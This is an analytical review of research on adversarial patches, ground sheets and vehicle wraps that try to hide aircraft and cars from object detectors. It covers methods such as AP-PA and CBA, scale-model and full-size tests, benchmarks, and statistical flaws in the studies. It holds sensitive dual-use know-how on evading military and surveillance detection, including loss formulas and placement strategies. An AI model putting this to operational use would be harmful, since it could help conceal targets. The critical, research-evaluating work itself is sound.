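| Gray | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| White | 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Blue | Not tested | Not tested | 0.21 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a detector misses a car that originally scored 0.9 if camouflage lowers its score to 51% of that value (about 0.46), but still detects it at 75% (about 0.68).

The test used real cars photographed from real heights, but the conditions favored the attacker. The team computed each patch from photographs of the street or car park where they later used it, and attacked the same detector they had used to compute it. The physical test had no random patch for comparison. In the digital test, random roof patches lowered objectness by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The printed patches in the car park lowered it by 49% on the gray car and 25% on the white one, so on those cars the pattern may have added nothing to the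 effect of covering the roof. Objectness fell by 79% on the blue car, but the detector had given that car a lower score even without a patch. The street results are more convincing, because roof patches there lowered objectness by 66% to 80%.

In the digital test, the strips lowered objectness by 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but the roof patch did better on the real cars. Chinese researchers later found the same reversal with aircraft.

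### AP-PA: a patch that grows with the aircraft

A patch computed for one size is less effective at another. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank their large patch to the size of the small one, its advantage over random noise fell from 47 percentage points to 24. *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (2021), from Central South University in Changsha, proposed patches that adapt to the size of each aircraft. Lian, Mei and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an took up the idea in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) and called their method AP-PA, for adaptive-patch-based physical attack.

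AP-PA keeps the area of the patch at a fixed share *r* of the area of the aircraft's box. For a box of width *w* and height *h*, the side of the square patch is

$$s=\sqrt{r\,w\,h}$$

If the patch covers 4% of the box's area, it is 13 pixels wide in a box of 70 by 60 pixels but only 4 pixels wide in a box of 20 by 20, so a small aircraft leaves almost no room for a pattern. The program puts the patch either in the center of the aircraft or next to it, at a distance that also depends on the size of the box.

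The loss differs from the Dutch one in a single respect:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i(\text{obj})+\alpha L_{\text{smooth}}+\beta L_{\text{print}}$$

*P*<sub>i</sub>(obj) is the objectness of detection *i*, *n* is the number of detections in the image, and the other two terms are the usual penalties for abrupt changes and unprintable colors. Adhikari and colleagues lowered only the highest objectness score in the image. In an image of ten aircraft, their program learns from one of them at each step, while AP-PA learns from all ten. But an aircraft whose score falls below the threshold of 0.4 no longer counts as a detection and drops out of the average. The optimizer then stops lowering its score, so a more cautious operator with a threshold of 0.3 may still see it.

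Lian and colleagues also computed patches with Thys's method to compare the two approaches. With patches placed on the aircraft and each tested on the detector used to compute it, AP-PA was stronger on eight of ten detectors. The gain was only two to four percentage points on the YOLO models where AP-PA did better, and 14 points on Faster R-CNN.

They trained all the detectors on DOTA and computed the patches on a second set of overhead images. The table shows average precision for seven of the ten detectors, with detections on unpatched images again set to 100%.

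| Detector | Random patch on the aircraft | AP-PA on the aircraft | AP-PA beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94% | 6% | 21% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 59% | 65% |
| YOLOv5s | 95% | 64% | 61% |
| YOLOv5x | 97% | 74% | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 33% | 30% |
| SSD | 76% | 25% | 45% |
| Swin Transformer | 89% | 74% | 58% |

The abstract reports drops of up to 87.86% in white-box tests and 85.48% against a detector not used to compute the patch. Both figures come from YOLOv2, which was by far the easiest to fool. On YOLOv3 and the five versions of YOLOv5, average precision with a patch on the aircraft stayed between 59% and 84%, even in white-box tests.

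How well a patch transferred depended mostly on the detector under attack. A patch computed on Swin Transformer barely affected Swin Transformer itself but lowered Faster R-CNN to 30%, slightly lower than the patch computed on Faster R-CNN did. The Faster R-CNN patch left every YOLOv5 version at 81% or more. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use therefore depends heavily on it being easy to fool.

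The patches beside the aircraft seem surprisingly effective, given that the Dutch patch in that position had left average precision at 83% on the same public version of YOLOv2. But Lian and colleagues did not test a random patch there, because they assumed that a patch covering none of the aircraft would have no effect. That assumption is risky, since Du and colleagues' random strips on the ground had lowered the objectness of cars by 22%.

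Patches with 50 by 50 colored squares did about as well in most cases as patches with 150 by 150, and the coarser patches did clearly better against Swin Transformer. This fits the resolution example, because most of the finer detail would never reach the detector.

For a physical test, Lian and colleagues first photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in an existing overhead image. This shows that the colors survive printing, but the patches and aircraft were photographed separately. They then photographed model aircraft with patches on them from several angles and distances. They present these results as pictures with detection boxes and report neither a success rate nor the height of the camera.

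### CBA: a bare aircraft on patterned ground

The next year, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the same university published *CBA*, or Contextual Background Attack, which leaves the aircraft untouched and puts a large printed sheet under it. They had concluded from attention maps of overhead images that detectors rely heavily on the ground around an aircraft. A sheet on the ground can also be much larger than a patch on the fuselage without covering the aircraft. A team at the Beijing Institute of Technology had already placed objects on a patterned background in *Universal physical adversarial attack via background image* (2022), partly because gluing patches onto objects with complicated shapes is impractical.

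To compute the sheet, Lian and colleagues photographed a model aircraft on a black surface and had software trace its outline. The optimizer may change only the pixels outside that outline. The program puts the sheet beside each aircraft in the training images, because those aircraft have other shapes and a sheet laid over them would cover their wings or tails. It then lowers the average objectness of everything the detector finds, both the aircraft in the image and the photographed one on the sheet. The loss is AP-PA's without the term for printable colors.

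In the digital test, the sheet also lies beside the aircraft, so the results do not measure the intended use, in which the aircraft stands on the sheet. White-box average precision ranged from 29% to 75% across ten detectors, no better overall than AP-PA's patch in the same position.

The physical test used 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, which makes a 35-meter aircraft about 9 centimeters long. Lian and colleagues computed a separate sheet for each of 20 detectors and recorded the average confidence over the 18 models, counting any confidence below 0.2 as zero. They also tested printed AP-PA patches on the same models. The table shows white-box results.

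| Detector | No pattern | AP-PA on the aircraft | AP-PA beside the aircraft | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

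CBA hid all 18 models from ten of the 20 detectors. It worked least well against VarifocalNet, a single-stage detector. To test whether a large sheet would confuse a detector whatever its pattern, Lian and colleagues enlarged AP-PA's patches to the same size and put them in the same position. The enlarged patches barely changed the scores, which suggests that the pattern matters and not just the size.

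The table is also the best available test of AP-PA, and it comes from the group that invented the method. The patch had almost no effect when placed beside model aircraft. It had cut Faster R-CNN's average precision to 30% in the digital test, but Faster R-CNN still recognized the model aircraft with an average confidence of 0.97. Average precision and confidence are different measures, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap. Like the Australian strips, the patch worked well when software pasted it into an image but poorly when printed.

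The CBA sheets transferred well between many detectors. The one computed on YOLOv5n hid every model from seven other detectors. Lian and colleagues write that average confidence stayed at or below 0.208 on all the detectors they had not used, but their larger table gives 0.391 for YOLOv5m. The sheet computed on YOLOv2 transferred badly and left YOLOv3 at 0.88, almost its normal score. Lian and colleagues suspect that the optimizer can learn only enough from such a weak detector to fool that detector.

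A full-size CBA sheet would be cumbersome, because a square as wide as a 35-meter aircraft covers more than 1,200 square meters. The sheet protects the aircraft only while it is parked there, and anyone who looks at the image can see the sheet. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) mention a background patch from 2025 that addresses the size problem through Pareto efficiency. A patch is Pareto efficient if no smaller patch works as well and no patch of the same size works better, so the designer can choose from a range of sizes. *An Adaptive Adversarial Patch-Generating Algorithm* describes a method for hiding ground units from the onboard detectors of small drones. The method searches for the best patch size for each object by repeatedly halving the range of remaining sizes.

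### Matching the patch to the light in the scene

A patch placed beside an aircraft may fool a detector in digital tests but fail when printed, partly because software pastes it in without adjusting it to match the photograph. In a hazy photograph, white runway paint may have a brightness of only 0.7, while the pasted patch can still contain pure white at 1.0. The optimizer can then produce a patch that depends on a contrast no camera would record.

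In *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, from the group around Zou and Shi at Beihang, account for how the scene's light and air change a patch's appearance while they optimize it. They use image harmonization, which adjusts the colors and brightness of a pasted object to match the picture around it. To control these conditions in their tests, they built 3D scenes with graphics software. Such tests can separate the effect of sunlight from that of haze, which is nearly impossible outdoors, but they are still usually classed as digital rather than physical. Members of the group also published *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against Aerial Object Detection With Feature-Aligned Expandable Textures* (2024).

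Du and colleagues had tried a cruder method, adding artificial rain, snow, fog and bright sun to the training images. To their surprise, the resulting patches lowered objectness less than patches trained without the added weather, even on images with artificial weather. Random weather requires one patch to work in all conditions, whereas harmonization fits the patch to the conditions already in each image.

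### What the 2026 transfer study adds

Woo and Lee, at Incheon National University in South Korea, returned to the Australian experiment in June 2026. They conclude that strips around a car work best in digital tests, that roof patches work best on real cars, and that artificial weather does not help. They credit the physical results in their table to Du and colleagues, and both the figures and the numbers of video frames match the Australian ones exactly. The evidence from real cars therefore still comes from one experiment with three cars.

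New figures from their digital tests raise doubts about the conclusions. Woo and Lee tested YOLOv3 on images of the side street and reported both mean average precision and the reduction in objectness.

| Patch | Mean average precision | Average reduction in objectness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | |
| Roof, random | 20% | 29% |
| Roof, computed without weather | 6% | 73% |
| Roof, computed with weather | 4% | 54% |
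| Strips, random | 27% | 21% |
| Strips, computed without weather | 7% | 86% |
| Strips, computed with weather | 5% | 79% |

Woo and Lee rank the patches by objectness, which is also the quantity the optimizer lowers. Ranking them by mean average precision reverses the order. The roof patches then do slightly better than the strips, and the patches computed with artificial weather do slightly better than those computed without it. These differences are small but consistent, even when the test images contain artificial weather. The advice against weather training therefore depends on the choice of measure. The strips' weaker result on real cars is also less surprising if they were never clearly better in digital tests.

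Woo and Lee offer a sensible explanation for the rest of the puzzle. A roof patch stays in the same place on the car as it moves. Strips depend on their position relative to the car, and a small error in laying them out, a shadow or a change of viewpoint can disturb their effect. The same reasoning would fit AP-PA's patch beside the aircraft, but it fits CBA less well, since CBA's sheet touches the aircraft on all sides and worked well on the models.

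A random sheet on a car's roof lowers mean average precision from 56% to 20%, which is 36 of the 50 percentage points that the optimized patch removes. Woo and Lee write that the optimized pattern causes most of the damage, which is true by objectness but not by mean average precision. The roof is most of what the detector sees of a car from above, so a plain tarpaulin might have much of the same effect. An overhead test without a random or plain cover of the same size therefore shows little about the pattern's effect.

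They also varied the weight of the smoothness penalty for the strips. Objectness fell by 33% with no penalty, by about 80% with a moderate one and by 47% with a very strong one, which left the strips nearly a single color. Too little or too much smoothing also weakened the attack in Lian and colleagues' tests of printed CBA sheets. On street-level cars, smoothing slightly weakened FCA but strengthened RAUCA. The case for coarse shapes is stronger from above, probably because targets cover so few pixels. Woo and Lee's software shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels before detection, which would blur away fine noise on a strip 20 centimeters wide even if printing and photography lost no detail.

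### Full-size aircraft and real satellites

None of these studies describes a test with a printed pattern on or around a full-size aircraft, and none includes a satellite photograph of a printed pattern. Researchers did use real satellite images from DOTA, but they added the patches with software. The greatest height from which any of them photographed a real vehicle with a pattern was 60 meters, using the Australian drone. Di, Cai and colleagues have since photographed a wrapped full-size car from a drone in China.

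Scale models do not close this gap. At 1:400 scale, a camera one meter above the table corresponds to one 400 meters above an airfield, but that meter of air contains no haze. The models may also fill far more pixels in the photograph than an aircraft does in a satellite image. Researchers could easily test the effect of size by shrinking their photographs until each model spans 70 pixels or fewer. The CBA results would be stronger evidence if they held up at that size.

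More recent work has used similar methods. In *Dual ensemble enhanced physical attacks on aerial detection* (2025), researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University again tested their patches on scaled-down scenes. *The vanishing truth patch* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes a patch that adapts to the size of its target. This study is closer to military use because its test images come from MAR20, a collection of overhead pictures of military aircraft. But the three detectors used in the tests are versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, which were already old by 2026.

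Full-surface textures may become useful again against drones, which fly low and see a vehicle's sides as well as its roof. *Fully covered adversarial camouflage* (2025), from Harbin Institute of Technology, uses a differentiable renderer to compute such a texture against drone-based detectors. The abstract reports digital and physical experiments and a "temporal attack success rate" of 84.5%, presumably measured across video frames. A high success rate across frames would matter more to a drone operator than success in single photographs, because a vehicle missed in most frames can still be detected in the rest.

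## How do researchers test whether a pattern works in the physical world?

Researchers usually begin by pasting a pattern into existing images, and few go on to test it on a real vehicle. *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the group around Zou and Shi at Beihang's School of Astronautics, covers 114 papers published since 2016. The two main reasons it gives why a pattern may fail outside the computer are that printers and cameras change the pattern and that the attacker cannot control the weather or the observer's position and software. The review does not count how many of the papers include a physical test.

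The table lists the types of test, from the least realistic to the most.

| Test | What it can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern pasted into images | Whether the detector reacts to the pattern at all | Printing, gloss, curved panels, the lens, motion, and usually the light and weather in the scene |
| Simulator | Angle, distance, curved panels, simulated light and weather | Ink, real paint or film, a real lens and sensor |
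| Printed picture, photographed again | Ink colors, lens, sensor noise | Curved panels, vehicle gloss, long distances, weather |
| Toy or 3D-printed model | Printing and camera together with a solid shape and real shadows | Long distances, weather, film and seams at full size, usually realistic motion |
| Full-size object outdoors | All of these, in the conditions on the day | Other weather, places and vehicles |

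### Pasted patterns and simulators

Pasting a pattern into photographs takes little effort, so a researcher can test it on thousands of images. The result depends on how carefully the software places the pattern. Peng and colleagues describe REAP, a benchmark of 14,651 road sign images whose software fits each patch to the sign's position, the camera angle and the light in the photograph. Existing patch attacks did poorly on REAP, which suggests that some high success rates would fall even in a more careful digital test.

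Peng and colleagues list five simulators. CARLA is the most common, used in nine of the works they cite. They cite one study each for the game engine Unity, the 3D graphics program Blender, the robot simulator Gazebo and Baidu's driving platform Apollo. Blender can produce very realistic images, but it has few ready-made scenes and building new ones is laborious. The Beihang group used Blender for overhead views. Gazebo is weak at rendering realistic surroundings.

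In a simulator, researchers can repeat a scene exactly and change only the paint, and they can test far more views than they could outdoors. Liang and colleagues moved their camera around the car in two-degree steps at eight heights, which gives 1,440 views at each distance. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) used 60 places in CARLA to compute its pattern and another 20 to test it, with four kinds of light and distances of 5 to 40 meters. Separate test locations matter because a pattern can become too closely fitted to the streets used to compute it.

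Peng and colleagues nevertheless regard simulation as a supplement to real tests. Nobody can fully remove or easily measure the difference between a simulator and the real world.

### Printing a picture and photographing it

In the simplest physical test, researchers print the pattern and photograph it. Peng and colleagues credit Kurakin and colleagues with first showing that altered images could still fool a classifier after printing. This test shows whether the pattern survives the printer's limited range of colors and the camera sensor's noise. Testing on a flat sheet reveals little about how the pattern would perform on a car door, which curves, reflects the sky and turns away from the camera.

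### A 3D-printed car on a turntable

A solid model lets researchers test a pattern on a three-dimensional shape. Duan and colleagues, mainly from two army universities, used one to test Adv-Camou, a pattern that covers the body of a jeep and is meant to fool image classifiers, not detectors. They computed the pattern using four classifiers at once, aiming to have the jeep labeled a "tractor".

Duan and colleagues first tested their pattern in a simulated city, with 120 views in bright light and 120 in dim light. Inception-v3, one of the four classifiers, labeled the jeep a tractor in 89% of the bright images and 75% of the dim ones. On the other three classifiers, which the researchers had not used to compute the pattern, it succeeded in 49% to 87% of bright images and 16% to 77% of dim ones. A second pattern, meant to produce the label "traffic light", succeeded in only about 30% of images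 on Inception-v3. The researchers suspect that "tractor" was easier because tractors also have prominent wheels.

They also submitted 100 images to a commercial classifier from the company Clarifai, which labeled 42 of them as tractors. This is a good result against unfamiliar software, but the images appear to come from the simulator, which would make this a digital test.

For the physical test, the researchers 3D-printed the jeep with its pattern, put it on a turntable and filmed five videos of it with a phone. Inception-v3 labeled the jeep a "tractor" in 58% to 72% of the frames in each video and 66% overall, which is a white-box result. The videos contain 2,122 frames (the paper's total of 2,126 is an error). If the frames were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, but neighboring frames are nearly identical. Counting each video as one measurement gives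 a margin of about 7 points, and all five videos show the same printed jeep.

Duan and colleagues report no result for a plain printed jeep. The classifiers recognized every plain jeep in the simulator, but they may be less reliable on a small plastic jeep on a turntable. 3D printing also avoids the stretched or misaligned film that can occur when wrapping a real car.

### What a 1:24 model stands for

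Many researchers use toy cars at a scale of 1:24, as Lou and colleagues did for R-PGA. At this scale, a car 4.8 meters long becomes a model 20 centimeters long. An object's size in a photograph depends on its length divided by its distance from the camera:

$$\frac{0.2\ \text{m}}{1\ \text{m}}=\frac{4.8\ \text{m}}{24\ \text{m}}=0.2$$

With the same camera, a 1:24 scale model car at 1 meter covers as many pixels as the real car at 24 meters. The perspective is also the same, because every distance shrinks by the same factor.

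The air does not shrink. Light from the real car crosses 24 meters of it, and light from the model only one. The standard formula for haze gives the share of contrast that remains at distance *d* as

$$C=e^{-3.9\,d/V}$$

where *V* is the visibility. With a visibility of 10 kilometers, 24 meters of air removes only about 1% of the contrast. In fog with a visibility of 200 meters, it removes 37%, while one meter removes 2%. A toy test on a clear day therefore loses little by leaving out the air, but it cannot stand in for a test in fog.

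The short range is a bigger limitation. To represent a car 500 meters from a drone, the model would have to be almost 21 meters from the camera. A model that spans 800 pixels at 1 meter would span only 38 at that distance. The surroundings are also out of scale, since a 2-centimeter pebble next to the model looks like a half-meter boulder. This mismatch may affect the plain and patterned models alike.

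### Full-size vehicles

A full-size test is expensive and hard to repeat. The tester has to close a road and cover the car, and the light and weather will have changed by the next attempt. Di, Cai and colleagues tested a wrapped car against ordinary detectors. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* compares photographs of a full-size Audi in its normal paint, with the CNCA pattern from Harbin, and with the paper's own pattern. The comparison with a rival pattern is unusual and useful. But the target was driving software that combines images from several cameras into an overhead map, so the results do not carry over directly to a detector that examines single images.

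### Shared benchmarks

In 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* covered 69 papers and listed a uniform physical test among the things the field still needed. Researchers have since built shared benchmarks for vehicle patterns, but these run in simulators.

*Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared three patterns on three detectors. The researchers, from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, Beihang and a national simulation laboratory, varied the angle, distance and location in the driving simulator CARLA and added seven traffic scenes. The patterns lowered average precision by a mean of 7 percentage points on YOLOv6, 9 on Faster R-CNN and 13 on YOLOv3.

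In Jiang and colleagues' test, FCA lowered YOLOv3's average precision by only 9 points, compared with 37 in Liang and colleagues' simulator test. The patterns may have had so little effect because Jiang and colleagues computed each texture in a single pass through the training images. They suggest that attack methods may be approaching a limit, but ACTIVE and RAUCA have had much larger effects in simulators.

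In one scene, two detectors reportedly scored about 7 points higher on the camouflaged car than on the plain one. The table lists this result under a scene where both had already scored 99% or more, so an increase that large is impossible. The table's first row repeats the overall averages, so the rows are probably shifted by one. The result would then belong to a scene with a left turn.

In *PADetBench* (2024), Lian, Pan and colleagues made a much larger comparison, testing 23 attacks on 48 detectors. Jiawei Lian had earlier developed the aircraft patches AP-PA and CBA. For each pattern in the main comparison, the researchers generated 7,200 images, using the same places, camera positions and ten weather conditions. They also tested a plain vehicle and one covered in random noise.

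ACTIVE was among the strongest vehicle patterns and reduced recall by more than 70% on some detectors, while other patterns never reduced it by as much as 20%. EfficientNet, RTMDet, the YOLO models and the transformer detector DDQ were the hardest to fool. The table gives average precision for some of the 48 detectors.

| Detector | Plain | Random noise | ACTIVE | Difference between noise and ACTIVE |
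|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 14% | 23 points |
| DETR | 64% | 11% | 5% | 7 points |
| PVT | 83% | 72% | 36% | 36 points |
| RTMDet | 88% | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
| YOLOv5 | 89% | 76% | 74% | 2 points |
| YOLOv7 | 91% | 77% | 76% | 1 point |
| YOLOv8 | 93% | 79% | 76% | 3 points |

On the three YOLO models, ACTIVE did hardly better than random noise. It looked much stronger when Lian and colleagues left out rain, snow, fog, night and long distances. Average precision on YOLOv7 was then 41% with ACTIVE, compared with 85% with random noise. They conclude that earlier tests had been too easy.

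Hard conditions do not, however, weaken a pattern equally against every detector. Against PVT, a detector with a transformer-based image network, ACTIVE's advantage over random noise was 27 points in the easy conditions and 36 in the full test.

### Weaknesses that recur

Many physical tests use about 100 photographs of each pattern. If the photographs are independent, 100 are enough to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, but distinguishing 50% from 60% requires nearly 400 of each pattern. Differences of 3 or 5 points between methods on scale models may therefore be due to chance. More photographs of the same toy also don't show whether the result holds for a second print or a different car.

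The detectors are often dated. In a 2025 study, Liang and colleagues computed their pattern on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. The 2026 study with 80 CARLA locations also used YOLOv3 as one of the four models for computing its pattern. PADetBench includes 48 detectors, but all are versions trained on COCO, so a high rank there is weak evidence about a detector trained on drone images or military vehicles.

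As with overhead patches, researchers can isolate the effect of the computed pattern only by comparing it with a control paint. In PADetBench, Faster R-CNN lost 63 points with ACTIVE and 40 with random noise alone. But in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tested vehicles live in CARLA over 400 frames, a random texture had little effect. Because the effect of a control paint varies this much, researchers need to measure it in each experiment.

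A researcher testing outdoors with one car may photograph it plain on one day and covered with the pattern on another, when the sun and clouds are different. Lian and colleagues reviewed more than 40 attack methods and found that most of the experiments did not compare patterns under matching conditions. In one example they show, the camera angle and shadows differ between the photographs being compared. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers with shadows alone, so a difference in shadows could explain part of a pattern's apparent success.

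Researchers calculate the attack success rate in different ways. Peng and colleagues base it on recall, while Lian and colleagues use both recall and average precision. Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the wrong label they chose, so a jeep mislabeled "plow" counts as a failure if they chose a different label. A 66% success rate may therefore be a stronger result in one paper than in another.

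### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would use a full-size vehicle with at least four coverings: its normal paint, ordinary camouflage, a random pattern with the same colors and coverage, and the adversarial pattern. Ideally, identical vehicles would stand side by side. With only one vehicle, the testers could mark the camera positions, change the order of the coverings and repeat the series on several days. They would also test at more than one site and with a second print.

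The testers would report the vehicle's size in pixels as well as its distance, since a better lens can make a distant car as easy to detect as a near one. The detectors would include current models and at least one trained on images taken from the same height, and some would not have been used to compute the pattern. The testers would fix the confidence threshold in advance and publish the number of hits and misses for every detector and covering, including the unsuccessful ones.

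For video, researchers would also report how long the vehicle stays undetected. Peng and colleagues describe a comparable step in research on self-driving cars, where Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attack on a stop sign kept the car from stopping in time. For a camouflaged vehicle, the equivalent would be the share of complete drone passes in which the software never detects it.

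## What happened when a full-size car was wrapped?

In March 2026, Di and colleagues posted miss rates for a real car wrapped in adversarial camouflage. The wrap had a much smaller effect than the same texture had in digital tests. YOLOv5 was the most affected of six detectors, missing the wrapped car in 17% of photographs and the plain car in 4%. Di and colleagues are the Rocket Force group in Xi'an, again writing under the name Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology.

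### From a 3D model to a Peugeot

For this test, the researchers reused a texture that their group had computed against YOLOv3 for a different car. They transferred it to a Peugeot 307 sedan by matching hood to hood and door to door, then scaling and rotating each piece separately, because stretching the whole texture at once would have distorted it. Software then blended the colors where neighboring pieces no longer lined up.

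The texture also had too little detail for a full-size car. The group had sized it for a 1:24 model, and a real car has 576 times the surface area. Enlarging it alone would have left it blurred or visibly pixelated, so they used SwinIR, a neural network that sharpens enlarged images. SwinIR adds plausible-looking detail, which the group had not optimized to fool a detector.

The researchers checked the colors against those a printer can produce and used matte film to limit reflections. The film did not cover the windows, wheels or headlights.

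The researchers photographed the car outdoors, first plain and then wrapped, with its front facing each of the four compass directions. They took pictures while walking around it at two distances and from a roof about two stories up. They ran the 394 photographs through six detectors trained on COCO, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. YOLOv3 was not among the six, so all the results measure how well the texture transfers to other detectors.

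### The daytime results

Average precision in this table is at a box overlap of 0.5.

| Detector | Miss rate, plain → wrapped | Change in points | Average precision, plain → wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% → 17.00% | +13.13 | 98.80% → 94.06% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% → 10.50% | +5.84 | 98.67% → 95.93% |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% → 7.35% | +2.96 | 99.04% → 97.21% |
| RT-DETR | 0% → 2.50% | +2.50 | 99.50% → 98.43% |
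| SSD | 14.10% → 12.70% | −1.40 | 99.50% → 98.50% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% → 10.40% | −3.20 | 97.40% → 92.00% |

SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the car less often when it was wrapped. Di and colleagues suggest several reasons, including differences between the detectors and changes in conditions between the two sets of photographs, but chance is a simpler explanation. They do not say how many of the 394 photographs show the plain car. An even split would give 197 of each, and with samples of that size, a difference of about 5 percentage points could be due to chance for most of these detectors. YOLOv5's increase, from about 8 missed photographs to about 33, is clearly larger than that. YOLOv8's is borderline, and the other four changes could all be due to chance.

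Some of the misses were cars that the detector detected but mislabeled, for example as a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase, so the share of photographs in which it detected nothing must be lower than the miss rate. The researchers do not report the two kinds of failure separately.

The low threshold, by contrast, understates the wrap's effect. In one published photograph, the detector found the wrapped car with a confidence of 0.74, down from 0.90 for the plain car. That counts as a failed attack at a threshold of 0.25, but an operator who had set the threshold at 0.8 would have missed the car. Such a drop hardly changes average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores. Miss rates at several thresholds would have shown how much the wrap weakened the detectors. Du and colleagues plotted detection rates this way for the patches they put on real cars in Australia.

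### Simulation, scale model and real car

Di and colleagues compare the Peugeot results with earlier ones from simulated images and a scale model. Precision, which they call P@0.5, is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Each cell gives precision for the plain car, then for the patterned one.

| Detector and measure | Simulated images | Scale model | Peugeot |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, miss rate | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
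| YOLOv5, precision | 78.39% → 52.12% | 97.40% → 45.13% | 98.83% → 93.44% |
| YOLOv8, miss rate | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| YOLOv8, precision | 77.14% → 50.73% | 90.31% → 41.83% | 97.34% → 91.46% |
| RT-DETR, miss rate | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0% → 2.50% |
| RT-DETR, precision | 83.43% → 57.49% | 99.84% → 98.58% | 97.59% → 97.98% |

The camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 points in the digital test and by 13 points on the full-size Peugeot. The researchers describe this as a loss of about 60% of the attack's strength, but the loss was smallest for YOLOv5. By the same calculation, it was 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR.

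Part of this difference may arise because the simulated images were harder for YOLOv5, which missed the plain car in 29% of them but in only 4% of the real ones. A texture that lowers every score by 0.2 will hide a car that scored 0.4, but not one that scored 0.9. Counting only the cars that the detector found without the pattern partly corrects for this. By that measure, the texture removed 43% of YOLOv5's detections in simulation and 14% on the Peugeot, which is still a large difference.

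On the scale model, the pattern caused YOLOv5 to make many false detections but did not hide the car. YOLOv5's precision fell from 97% to 45%, yet it missed the patterned model less often than the plain one. For every 100 patterned model cars, it drew about 80 correct boxes and 97 wrong ones, compared with 68 correct and 2 wrong for the plain model. RT-DETR drew almost no false boxes but missed the patterned model nearly twice as often as the plain one. Di and colleagues describe the scale model as an intermediate stage between simulation and reality, but YOLOv5's miss rate did not follow that progression.

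The paper also reports a stricter average precision, which is averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95 and so rewards boxes that fit closely. In simulation, the texture cut this score by 35 to 46 points. On the Peugeot, it fell from 88.10% to 86.14% for YOLOv5 but rose slightly for the other two detectors, from 87.85% to 88.40% for YOLOv8 and from 88.30% to 90.72% for RT-DETR. These small increases more likely come from differences between the two sets of photographs than from the wrap helping the detectors place their boxes, and they give an idea of how large such differences can be.

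### Evening and overhead photographs

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. All three detected it more often than in the daytime, and the researchers conclude that the pattern is less effective in poor light because the camera no longer captures its fine detail. Detectors then rely on the outline, the wheels and the windows.

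The detectors plausibly did better in the evening because the pattern faded in the dimmer light, but the numbers do not establish this, because there are no evening photographs of the plain car. SSD missed the plain car in 14% of the daytime photographs and the wrapped car in none of the evening ones. Fading cannot explain that difference, since even a car with no pattern was missed more often in the daytime. The evening photographs must have been easier for SSD for some other reason, perhaps the distance, the angle or the absence of glare. The same reason may account for much of YOLOv5's improvement.

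They also took 26 photographs with a small drone. In overhead views, YOLOv5 labeled the wrapped car a "snowboard", YOLOv9 and DETR labeled it a "cell phone", and Faster R-CNN labeled it a "bottle". The researchers infer that the camouflage works especially well from above, where the camera sees mostly patterned roof and few of the parts that identify it as a car. They give only examples of these labels, without a miss rate or overhead results for the plain car.

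The drone photographs are very weak evidence that the wrap worked, because the detector might have done no better at recognizing an ordinary car from above. Liu and colleagues, who designed the PAV-Camou pattern, tested a plain simulated car with a detector that earlier camouflage studies had used. The detector's accuracy dropped rapidly once the camera was more than 45 degrees above the horizontal, and from the top it always labeled the car a "cell phone".

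### Why the effect was so small

Di and colleagues propose several causes. Transferring the pattern to another car stretched and cropped it, and enlarging it made it blurred and distorted. Printing, the film's surface and changing daylight altered the colors that reached the camera. The bare windows and wheels still looked like parts of a car. Liang and colleagues likewise blamed uncovered tires for FCA's failure at eye level in simulation. Finally, the detectors were trained on a very large and varied set of photographs, which may have made them rely more on shape than on surface pattern.

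These causes are all plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them. An easy test would be to rerun the simulation with the transferred and enlarged texture on a 3D model of a Peugeot. If the miss rate stayed near 60%, the loss would have to come from printing, light or the real photographs. If it fell sharply, the transfer would be the cause, and a pattern computed for the Peugeot from the start might do much better.

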